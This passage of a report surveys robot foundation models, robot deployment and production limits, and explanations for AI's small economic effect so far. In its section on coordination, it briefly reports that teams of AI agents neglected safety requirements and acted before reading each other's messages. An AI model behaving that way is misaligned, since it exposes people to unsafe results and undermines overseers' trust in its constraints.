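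Dyna ran and scored all of these tests itself, and did not release the model or code with them. Outsiders could check part of the claim, because 27 of the 39 tasks in a separate test came from a public dataset. The Chinese company JD has also reported steady gains from human video, over a narrower range of about 5,300 to 53,000 hours. This makes Dyna's general finding more believable, although JD's results are also self-reported.

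A robot can finish a task without doing it well enough for customers. In Dyna's real-world evaluations, DYNA-2 and the company's earlier VLA, DYNA-1, both completed 99.9% of tasks, but DYNA-2's work met customers' quality standards 1.55 times as often. DYNA-1 therefore can't have met those standards more than about 65% of the time.

### Why force and touch are harder than recognition

Video of people leaves out some of the information that a robot most needs. The web has millions of pictures of mugs, but how hard to grip one depends on its weight, surface and contents, which pictures don't show reliably. A hand holding an egg can look much the same whether it is about to drop the egg or crush it. Teleoperation doesn't fully supply the missing information, because, as Potter notes, operators often can't feel what the robot is touching.

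π0.7 works from camera images and joint positions, without touch sensors. Figure has added sensors to its robots' fingertips that can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip, and cameras in the palms for when the hand blocks the view from the head. It has shown the robots unscrewing a bottle cap, picking a single pill out of a box and pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe. But there is no web-sized collection of touch readings to learn from, so developers have to record their own.

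Robots also have little time to react when they handle objects. A glass that slips off a 90 cm kitchen counter hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds. A robot that had just started a half-second sequence of movements would still be carrying it out when the glass landed. Faster control helps only if the model has learned how a glass looks or feels when it starts to slip.

### Recovering from mistakes

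As with software agents, good demonstrations rarely cover the situations that a robot's own mistakes create. If the robot grips a shirt two centimeters from the usual place, the cloth hangs differently, the next movement suits its position less well, and the error can grow. *LDA-1B* (2026) points out that imitation also makes poor use of lower-quality recordings, which still contain useful information about how objects respond.

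Small failure rates add up, as they do for agents on computers. π0.5's 83% success rate at tidying is an average over the parts of each task, such as individual objects. If each of ten objects in a room independently had an 83% chance of ending up in the right place, the robot would get all ten right only about 16% of the time.

A robot's performance can drift over time, even on repetitive jobs. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that systems before DYNA-1 typically became unstable after an hour or two and needed a person to correct them. For DYNA-1, Dyna trained a separate model to score the robot's progress, so that the robot could detect an error, try to recover and learn from the attempt.

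*Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses world models to help robots learn from failure. After a failed attempt, one model proposes corrections, a second predicts what each would do, and a third estimates which outcome is closest to success. The best corrections become training examples. Across seven real tasks, the success rate rose from 40% to 81% without human help. The method depends on failures that the robot can repair, such as dropping a towel, so it is less suited to tasks where a mistake could break something.

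Developers still deal with many failures one at a time. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says that the company's customers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Actor, used the company's models to run a wheel loader with nobody on board, filling dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah. Another, Almond, spent four days teaching a robot to smooth the rough edges of small metal parts used in its own assembly. Physical Intelligence hopes shared models will spare developers from starting from scratch, but it says construction, surgery and warehouse automation each still take an entire company.

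## How much physical work can robots do, and how fast could they spread?

Robots do a lot of paid physical work, but mostly in places that suit them. In September 2026, driverless taxis gave more than 1.5 million rides in California. The same month, Figure reported that its humanoid robots had succeeded in 56% of trials across three chores in homes they had never entered before.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February 2026. For each task, they chose the robot that did it best, whatever its shape. They considered its reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places. They left out most factory robots, which repeat a fixed script or have a human operator.

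| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; inspecting underwater sites |
| In pilot use | Delivering food; transporting a person through a large building |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
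| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Rivière and Denain concluded that robots work in settings that are controlled or tolerate error. Being 10 cm off course is harmless when a robot is crossing a room, but not when it is reaching for a glass.

### Factories

About five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A typical one welds the same joint on every car. The factory delivers each part to the same position, so the robot doesn't need to understand what it is doing. Foundation models could help robots do the remaining jobs, where parts vary or bend.

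The battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots placed sheet-metal parts for welding during a ten-month pilot in 2025. They moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds, but averaged only about 29 hours of work a week. BMW also added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage.

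Assembling many different parts is much harder. When Rivière and Denain wrote their review, no robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC. The closest attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture was by a UC Berkeley robot that held planks in place while a person drove the screws.

### Warehouses and laundries

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, moves items as different as books and bags of candy in and out of storage at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots like these succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%.

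A robot that handles 300 items an hour would need help three times an hour if it succeeds on 99% of them, but only about once every three hours if it succeeds on 99.9%. At the higher rate, one person could look after roughly ten times as many robots.

Dyna's robots have folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. A commercial laundry is more like a warehouse than a home, because the towels are much the same and the robot stays at one table.

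Robots meant for a wider range of jobs are less productive. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Galbot robot that picked boxes from the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and put them in a chute. It took about 40 seconds per box, although Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The company had to train the robot for about five minutes on each new product.

The logistics company GXO already pays to use Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics. By April 2026, Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) there, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). If a person needs half a minute per tote, moving 100,000 would take one full-time employee about 830 hours, or less than half a year.

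In November 2026, GXO agreed on a larger plan with another manufacturer, Apptronik. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that trials of Apptronik's Apollo robot in working warehouses will begin in 2027, and that the companies will measure each use against productivity and safety targets. If Apollo meets the targets, they intend to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. That would average at most 250 robots a year, compared with the more than 600,000 industrial robots that factories install annually.

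### Roads

Driverless cars are the most mature robots that work among the public. By September 2026 anyone could order a ride from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in 14 US cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo doesn't publish detailed fleet figures, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and at least 3,600 across the ten largest fleets.

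Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its two largest fleets in the state had at least 2,100 cars, so each car gave at most about 24 rides a day on average. Nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger, so the fare for each paid mile has to cover the cost of driving almost two miles.

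Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in the areas where they operate. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's own researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same places. The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars also prevent deaths. At the US rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average less than one death over that distance.

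Caterpillar and Komatsu have also deployed thousands of autonomous trucks at remote mines, where there are few pedestrians and the routes repeat.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Homes are the hardest of these settings because no two are alike and the owners keep moving things. To test its new model, Helix 2.5, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had trained the model elsewhere to make beds, fold towels and pick up toys, but it collected no data in the 30 homes and made no adjustments for them. The test therefore showed how the robots handled familiar tasks in new rooms with new objects.

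The results by task appear in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

| Task | What counted as success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in the right position, with the bed properly covered | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Picking up toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |
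| **All trials** | | **237 of 420 (56%)** |

A trial also failed if a person had to step in for safety or if the robot ran out of time.

A model trained on the same task data but not on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behavior, succeeded only 9% of the time on the same tests. Because Figure changed nothing else, this is good evidence that the human data made the difference. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind and that none of the tested tasks made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the gain can't come simply from training on many recordings of these three chores.

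The strict rules make the robots look worse on long tasks. If each of 14 toys had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% success rate on the whole task would mean about 94% per toy. By the same calculation, a 62% success rate on four towels would mean about 89% per towel. The robots may therefore handle a toy more reliably than a towel, even though they failed the toy task more often.

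Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, objected that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to handle new places, and that Figure's robots failed almost half the time. Sunday's own model had folded 778 of 785 items of clothing, or 99.1%. Sunday counted each garment separately, but at that rate its model would still fold four in a row about 96% of the time. The comparison isn't fair to Figure, though, because the two companies used different tasks and conditions. GeekPark (极客公园) thought the rented homes looked much like well-lit show homes.

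Figure expects more data to close the gap. It trained models on one, two, four and eight portions of Index, and each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. Figure used the three smaller runs to forecast the error of the largest almost exactly. But nobody has shown that success in homes will rise as smoothly as this error falls. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, wonders whether the robots could reach 95% success within months. To clear all 14 toys 95% of the time, a robot would need to succeed with about 99.6% of individual toys, cutting its failures from about one in 16 toys to one in 270.

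### Household tests in simulation

Robots did far worse on the longer and more varied tasks in a comparison of two simulated tests. In RLBench, a robot arm at a table mostly does short jobs such as opening a drawer, and the best result in early 2026 was 89.4%. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a robot does whole household activities, which require it to move between rooms, find things and handle many of them in order. The best result there was 12.4% (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*).

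Compounding errors could explain the whole difference. If a household activity consisted of 19 steps, each as difficult as an RLBench task, a robot with an 89.4% success rate per step would finish the whole activity about 12% of the time. Real activities don't divide so neatly, and moving around a house creates problems that a fixed arm never has. But a high score on short tasks isn't enough to predict how well a robot will do in a kitchen.

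### Holson's challenges

Robots have progressed at household tasks faster than the roboticist Benjie Holson expected. In September 2025 he published 15 household challenges, including turning a sock inside out, unlocking a door with a key and peeling an orange. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, though Understanding AI counts ten.

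Physical Intelligence taught its robot each task separately. For the sock task, a person controlled the robot for about eight hours to collect 176 good examples. Across the challenges, the robot succeeded 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. The company showed that robots could learn these skills quickly, but did not show that they could use them in someone else's house.

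Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. In January 2026, Holson set harder challenges, such as hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of them. Figure's robots have now made a bed, which is also on the new list, but they did it under Figure's own rules.

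Some newer models need far fewer examples. In August 2026 the robotics company Generalist said its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Skild AI soon said its model could do the same from a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. If these results hold up outside the companies' own tests, teaching a robot a new task will take minutes instead of days.

### Where people still step in

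Many robots described as autonomous still depend on people. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid that costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and the first US deliveries are due in 2026. NEO will do simple tasks alone, but owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise harder ones. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts at campuses and offices, but people took control in many unusual cases.

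| Robot | Stage | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxis | Paid service | Advise stuck cars remotely; clean, charge and repair them |
| Stretch | Paid deployment | Bring it to each container |
| Vulcan | Working in Amazon's warehouses | Deal with items it can't handle; keep out of its area |
| Digit | Paid deployment, small scale | Keep out of its enclosure |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Completed pilot | Work behind added barriers |
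| NEO | Advance orders | Supervise unfamiliar tasks remotely |
| Apollo at GXO | Planned trials | Decide whether it meets the targets |
| Helix 2.5 in homes | Company test | Intervene for safety |

Robots that need remote help can still save labor, depending on how many robots each person can supervise. If one person can supervise 20 robots, most of the work is still automatic, but a company that needs one operator per robot has only moved the worker to another building. Developers seldom publish this ratio, although it would be more useful to a buyer than most demonstration videos.

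### Touch, stamina and cost

Skeptics think robots lack the hands for most manual work. Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and doubts that today's humanoids will learn real dexterity without anything comparable. Holson shared some of this doubt and expected spreading peanut butter and turning a key to require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. A camera close to the fingers shows the rubber bending and the bread squashing, so the model can estimate the force.

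This is a good answer for work that a camera can see, but it doesn't help an electrician's robot connect a cable behind a panel, where people work by feel. Figure's fingertip sensors could help once developers have recorded enough touch data.

Robots also have trouble keeping track of long jobs. Physical Intelligence's most recent model can keep track of up to about 15 minutes of its work by summarizing it in text, but rebuilding an engine takes hours. Theophile Gervet, the president of Genesis AI, expects robotics companies to supply skills that last five or ten minutes and general AI companies to supply the planning. Understanding AI doubts that the two can be separated cleanly, because people often change their plan after noticing something while they work, as when a mechanic feels a stripped thread and stops to order a new part.

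The machines also wear out and overheat. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can lift for five to 15 minutes before it has to stop for about ten, so it works 33% to 60% of the time. Agility found that some of its robots fell when they crouched because a circuit board in the leg had gradually bent and pulled a cable loose. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, and better AI would not have prevented it.

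A robot on wheels can do many jobs. It stays upright when it loses power and costs less to build than one with legs, though it can't climb stairs. Holson prefers this design for safety. Light materials also make robots safer, but 1X still won't allow families with young children into its testing program.

Rivière and Denain consider speed less of an obstacle, because a robot that takes three to ten times as long as a person can work 20 hours a day. The longer day only partly makes up for the slowness, since in 20 hours such a robot would do between 2 and 6.7 hours' worth of human work. That may not matter in a household, where nobody has to watch the robot fold towels, but it would in a factory that pays for floor space.

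Slow work also makes supervision expensive. If a household rents NEO for $499 a month and uses it for 60 hours, with a remote operator paid $20 an hour helping for six of them, the total cost is $619, or about $10 per robot hour. If the robot is five times slower than a cleaner, those 60 hours replace only 12 hours of the cleaner's work, so each hour replaced costs about $52. If the robot worked at human speed without the operator, each hour replaced would cost about $8. Better software could therefore cut the price of a chore more than cheaper hardware would.

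Robot reliability seems to be improving. Generalist claims that its GEN-1 model reached production-level success rates across a broad range of skills (Ars Technica, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, 2026). But Brooks wrote in 2024 that a new technology had rarely gone from a lab demonstration to a deployed robot in under ten years. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins compare robot manipulation today with self-driving cars in 2015. If manipulation progressed at the same pace, it would reach Waymo's current position in about 2037.

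The comparison with driverless cars may be too pessimistic. A driverless car has to be safe at high speed before it can carry anyone, while a laundry robot can earn money even if it occasionally drops a towel. Developers of manipulation robots can also start from models that recognize most household objects, which Google's engineers couldn't do in 2015. For robots that lift heavy objects near people, though, the comparison is probably fair.

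### Would software AGI speed up robotics?

Some researchers expect AI to master screen work first and then solve many of the remaining problems in robotics. People already do some physical work remotely by operating cranes, drones and robot arms. An AI system that could do all remote work should be able to learn these jobs too. When a remote operator can make a robot fold a shirt, the robot's body is evidently good enough for the task, and it lacks only the software to do it without the operator.

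Software AGI could also do the engineering needed to put robots to work. A robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it, because someone has to plan the job, program the machine and fix its errors. Suppose a $100,000 robot needs $150,000 of this work. If AI cut the cost of the work by 80%, the total would fall from $250,000 to $130,000 without any change to the robot. Some of the five million industrial robots already in factories could take on more varied work with better software and a few cameras.

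Engineers can also often change the job to suit the robot. A machine that drives screws doesn't need a hand to hold the screwdriver, and a factory can use connectors that click together instead of cables that someone has to feed through a gap. The hardest work to automate would be repairs inside old buildings and equipment, which nobody designed for robots.

Anthropic found that newer general models are getting better at supervising a vision-language-action model (VLA), which controls a robot, by recognizing when one of its proposed movements will fail. On tasks the VLA could already do, adding a supervisor still made the results worse, though only slightly with the best models. On tasks the VLA couldn't do alone, the strongest models helped. General models did far worse when they controlled the arm directly, so being very good at screen work doesn't automatically give a model good motor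 control.

The main objection is that physical experiments take time. A million copies of an AI system could examine Agility's leg failure at once, but they would still have to wait for the next design to walk thousands of steps. Simulation would shorten the wait if it were accurate enough, and software AGI might improve the simulators, but simulators could not reproduce a fault that nobody had thought to include.

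I'd expect this to be a delay, not a permanent barrier. 

### How fast could factories make robots?

Even if the software were perfect, manufacturers would still have to build the robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world could make if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027. The last column gives the annual production rate they thought possible by the end of 2030.

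| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible annual rate, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable; 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable; 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | No separate estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | 33 million | 3.5 years | No separate estimate |
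| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable; 300–500 million ambitious |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month doubling time for humanoids because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity, not for useful work. They looked at how industries had responded to sudden demand. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilization for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, sudden demand multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

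Building new factories would cause the first delay. A manufacturer in China might build one in six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant in the US could take six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

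Precision gears are the tightest limit on parts. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for force. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids

That is about 30 times the number made in 2025, but it assumes nobody else buys these gears. Denain and Rivière thought strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. Hands with many motorized joints would lower those numbers.

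Even a year's output of 10 million robots could do only a small share of the world's physical work. Suppose 2 billion people do such work for 40 hours a week, and each robot works at human speed for 20 hours a day, seven days a week. One robot then does the work of 3.5 people, and half of the work would take about 286 million robots. At a constant 10 million a year, factories would need almost 29 years to make them. If production started at 10 million a year and doubled annually, they would need about five years. Neither figure includes replacements for robots that break down.

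The study assumes that people run the expansion. Altman imagines robots helping to build factories and other robots, which could shorten the later stages, but only after people had built many capable robots. On these estimates, robots could start to transform physical work within a few years of a software breakthrough, but they probably couldn't do most of it until well into the 2030s.

### AI instructions, human hands

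While robots are scarce, AI could direct people doing physical work. An AI agent watching through a phone or smart glasses could tell someone with no training how to replace a pump, check each step and order the right part. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, wrote in 2025 that AI guidance could make people productive at unfamiliar manual work with little training. Workers who had lost computer-based jobs could then help build factories that make robots.

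This would work best when the hard part is knowing what to do. Finding a fault in a heating system takes years of experience, but replacing the broken valve may take only ten minutes and a wrench. Plastering a wall is the opposite, because anyone can understand the instructions and still do the job badly. The law can also require a licensed electrician or nurse, however good the AI's advice is.

Using AI to guide human workers would also complicate the economic definition of AGI. Suppose a company used to pay a technician $60 an hour and now pays a beginner $25 to do the same repairs just as quickly with an AI's guidance. Measured by value, the AI does most of the job, because it has replaced $35 of the $60, or 58%. But a person still does every repair, so no job has been automated.

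## Why has the economy changed so little so far?

US businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the late 1940s. Over roughly the same period, the best AI score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41%.

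Investment in AI has risen much faster than measured productivity. Stanford HAI reports that companies worldwide invested $582 billion in AI in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, and that leading developers' revenue was growing at historically fast rates. But *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) reports no big effects on employment as of the end of October 2026.

### What the figures show

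Productivity grew faster in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The other three quarters of the year must have averaged about 1.6%, so the acceleration is recent, and a single quarter is a noisy measure. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3%. The Bureau gave no reasons for these changes.

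Average pay is still rising. Unit labor costs, which are hourly pay divided by output per hour, fell at an annual rate of 0.7% while output per hour rose at 3.6%, so hourly pay rose at about 2.9% before adjusting for inflation. Pay could be falling in the jobs most exposed to AI even if the average is rising.

Most organizations use AI, but few use agents widely. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025, 88% of the organizations in one survey used AI, and 70% used generative AI in at least one business function. A company can count as a user if one department drafts advertisements with a chatbot. In nearly every function, fewer than 10% of organizations had deployed agents. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but only 28.3% in the US.

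In studies that Stanford HAI cites, AI raised marketing output by 50%, made programmers 26% more productive and helped customer support staff get through about 15% more work. Gains like these have a small effect on the economy's total output if few people do that kind of work. Suppose programmers earn 3% of all pay. Making them 26% more productive would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.8% (0.26 × 3%), probably spread over several years.

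Productivity statistics also miss much of the value of free tools. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that, by early 2026, generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to US consumers than they paid for it. That is a real benefit, but at roughly half a percent of US GDP, it is far too small to mean that the statistics are missing an economic transformation.

The clearest sign of change is that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% from its 2024 level. Employers can cause a drop like this without laying anyone off, by hiring fewer graduates. Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, including 25 of each age from 22 to 25. Every year 25 of them turn 26, and the company normally hires 25 new graduates to replace them. If it hires only five one year, the young group shrinks by 20%, from 100 to 80, but the company's total falls by only 2%. Entry-level employment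 can therefore change well before total employment does.

AI may not be the only reason technology companies are taking on fewer graduates. Higher interest rates, or too much hiring in earlier years, would have the same effect. Still, a third of the organizations surveyed expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, while almost half expected little or no change.

### Why a fast tool can give a small gain

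Suppose a consultant needs ten hours to produce a report, eight for research and writing and two for meetings with the client. If AI makes the research and writing ten times as fast, they take 48 minutes. The meetings still take two hours, so the whole job takes 2.8 hours and is only about 3.6 times as fast. The general formula is

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

Here *s* is the share of the job that AI speeds up (0.8 in the example), and *k* is how many times faster it makes that share (10 in the example). Even if the AI worked instantly, the consultant would still spend two hours in meetings, so the speed-up could not exceed 5.

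| Share of the job that AI speeds up (*s*) | That share is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI is fast, making it useful for more of the job helps more than making it faster. Doubling *k* from 10 to 20 raises the consultant's speed-up from 3.6 to 4.2. Raising *s* from 80% to 90% instead would bring it to 5.3.

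The formula shows how much a bottleneck matters, but not what causes it. Researchers disagree about how much of the cause lies in the AI systems and how much in the people and companies that use them.

### Agents can't yet do whole jobs

The simplest explanation is that AI isn't good enough yet. None of the leading models has met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and an agent that needs someone to plan its work and fix its mistakes can do only part of a job.

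The timing supports this. The survey that found few companies using agents covers 2025, when the best agent could complete only a few percent of freelance projects, so most companies had little reason to deploy one. The latest productivity figures end in September 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, so no official statistic yet covers a period when companies could use a model that completes 41% of those projects.

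AI's limited ability is a weaker explanation for how little office work has changed. By February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals in about three-quarters of comparisons on the GDPval test. Eight months later, AI still had no big visible effect on employment. Either the test leaves out much of what these jobs require, or something besides ability is limiting AI's effect.

### Checking takes people's time

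Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating a task falls much faster than the cost of checking the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while checking depends on people's time and experience, and on how long a result takes to appear.

The bottleneck formula can include checking as an extra term, *v*, the time spent on checks as a share of the original job:

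speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k* + *v*)

If the consultant spends two hours checking the AI's research, the job takes 4.8 hours instead of 2.8, and the speed-up falls from 3.6 times to 2.1 times. Even if the AI worked instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times.

Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
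|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: adding up invoices that should match a statement | Runaway risk zone: an agent that changes a company's security settings all day |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: fixing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: choosing which employee will make a good manager |

They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code became popular first, since a person can check those results in seconds. The productivity studies fit this explanation too, because the largest gains came in structured work with results that are easy to monitor. But the same pattern would appear if AI were simply better at that kind of work, and it probably is, since reinforcement learning needs a score. Better evidence would come from tasks that agents do well but people check slowly. If companies still avoided agents for those tasks,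 the time needed for checking would be the likely reason.

Companies may also stop checking agents' work. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push them to do so, because each company gets the savings while others bear much of the risk. Official output could then rise faster than real value. For example, a consultant's report counts toward output when the client pays for it, even if an error in it costs the client a lot of money two years later. Using one AI to check another helps less than it seems to if both tend to miss the same errors.

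The decline in entry-level jobs could make AI's work harder to check. Senior accountants learned to spot errors partly by doing routine work as juniors. If AI takes over that work, fewer people will become good enough to check it. This effect would take years to appear, so it can't explain the current figures.

In February 2026, Catalini and colleagues wrote that AI would transform the global economy over the next 12 to 24 months, or by early 2028 at the latest. They don't expect slow checking to prevent this change.

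### Companies need coordination as well as skill

Imas and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, start from the fact that companies compete as groups, while most tests measure one AI system at a time. They illustrate this with an imaginary economy of 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers have the opposite scores, and two coordinators are bad at both but good at helping others work together. A company's competence depends on its members' average scores:

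competence = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ average coding score + 1 ÷ average writing score)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, because poor writing limits the work. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would be more competent than any person in this economy working alone, but less competent than the team.

Coordination determines how large a company should be. The best number of workers is

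1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* is their average coordination. At 0.75, the level of the coders and writers, the best size is 6. At 0.96 it is about 43. Above 1, a larger company always produces more per worker. People stay below 1 because they have limited attention, lose information when they hand work over and have their own careers to think about. Copies of an AI model could share complete files and unfinished work, so they might eventually pass 1.

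Agents still coordinate badly. Teams of agents have neglected safety requirements and acted before reading each other's messages. Imas and colleagues also cite Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, rather than to single agents working for a long time.

In the model, wages can fall while everyone keeps their job. When AI matches the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination, the coders and writers earn 30% less and the coordinators 46% less. AI also competes with the companies' product and lowers its price by about a third, so the coders' and writers' pay still buys about as much of that product as before. In a Substack note, Imas concluded that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before employment.

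Job losses can then come suddenly. In one version of the example, all 12 coders and writers keep their jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point companies made up entirely of AI become cheaper than human ones, and all 12 lose their jobs. A long period of stable employment is therefore weak evidence that employment will stay stable.

Imas and colleagues see signs of their model in today's leaner startups, flatter management structures and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. But the other explanations could also account for these trends, since experienced managers are also best able to check AI's work. Imas and colleagues call the example's production formula a little "ad hoc" and present its results as scenarios rather than forecasts. Poor coordination among agents is a good explanation for why companies made up entirely of AI haven't taken over, but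 a weaker one for why ordinary companies haven't gained more from single agents working under human managers.

### Organizations change slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to look for ways to make testing faster.

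*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity shows how long reorganization can take. At first, factory owners often replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old layout. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

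People have been quick to try AI, so any delay must come mainly from the time it takes to change how they work together. A bank can give its staff a chatbot in an afternoon, but to let an agent approve loans, it has to change its records, controls, job descriptions and perhaps its agreement with the regulator.

Kapoor and colleagues also partly agree that AI isn't good enough. They see a growing gap between how well it does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If agents can't do such work at all, a company can't speed it up by reorganizing around them.

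### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if AI stopped improving, or if individual agents became much more skilled but nothing else changed.

| Main obstacle | AI stops improving | Individual agents become much more skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't do whole jobs | Productivity gains soon level off | Large gains follow quickly |
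| Checking takes people's time | Gains continue only where checking gets cheaper | Quickly checked work changes most; elsewhere, companies wait for people or skip the checks |
| Agents coordinate badly | Companies made up entirely of AI stay small | Those companies still stay small, and coordinators gain relative to specialists |
| Organizations change slowly | Gains continue for years as companies reorganize | Established companies gain little at first, while new ones pull ahead |

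Even while AI keeps improving, freelance prices can help test whether its limited ability was the main obstacle to economic change. A client who wants a logo doesn't have to reorganize a company or coordinate a team of agents, and can judge the result in minutes. So if ability was the main obstacle, prices for the kinds of project that Fable 5.2 completes should fall within months. If they don't, clients may be finding it harder to specify and check the work than the Remote Labor Index suggests.

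The limited ability of AI agents is probably enough to explain why the economy changed so little through 2025. The other obstacles should matter more as agents improve, because a company has no reason to redesign its approval process for an agent that usually fails.

### What if computers could do all the work?

Even an AI that could do every job might not change the economy immediately. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which people know how to use computing power to do all valuable work, including physical work through machines. Each job takes a finite amount of computing, but that amount may be so large that employing a person is still cheaper.

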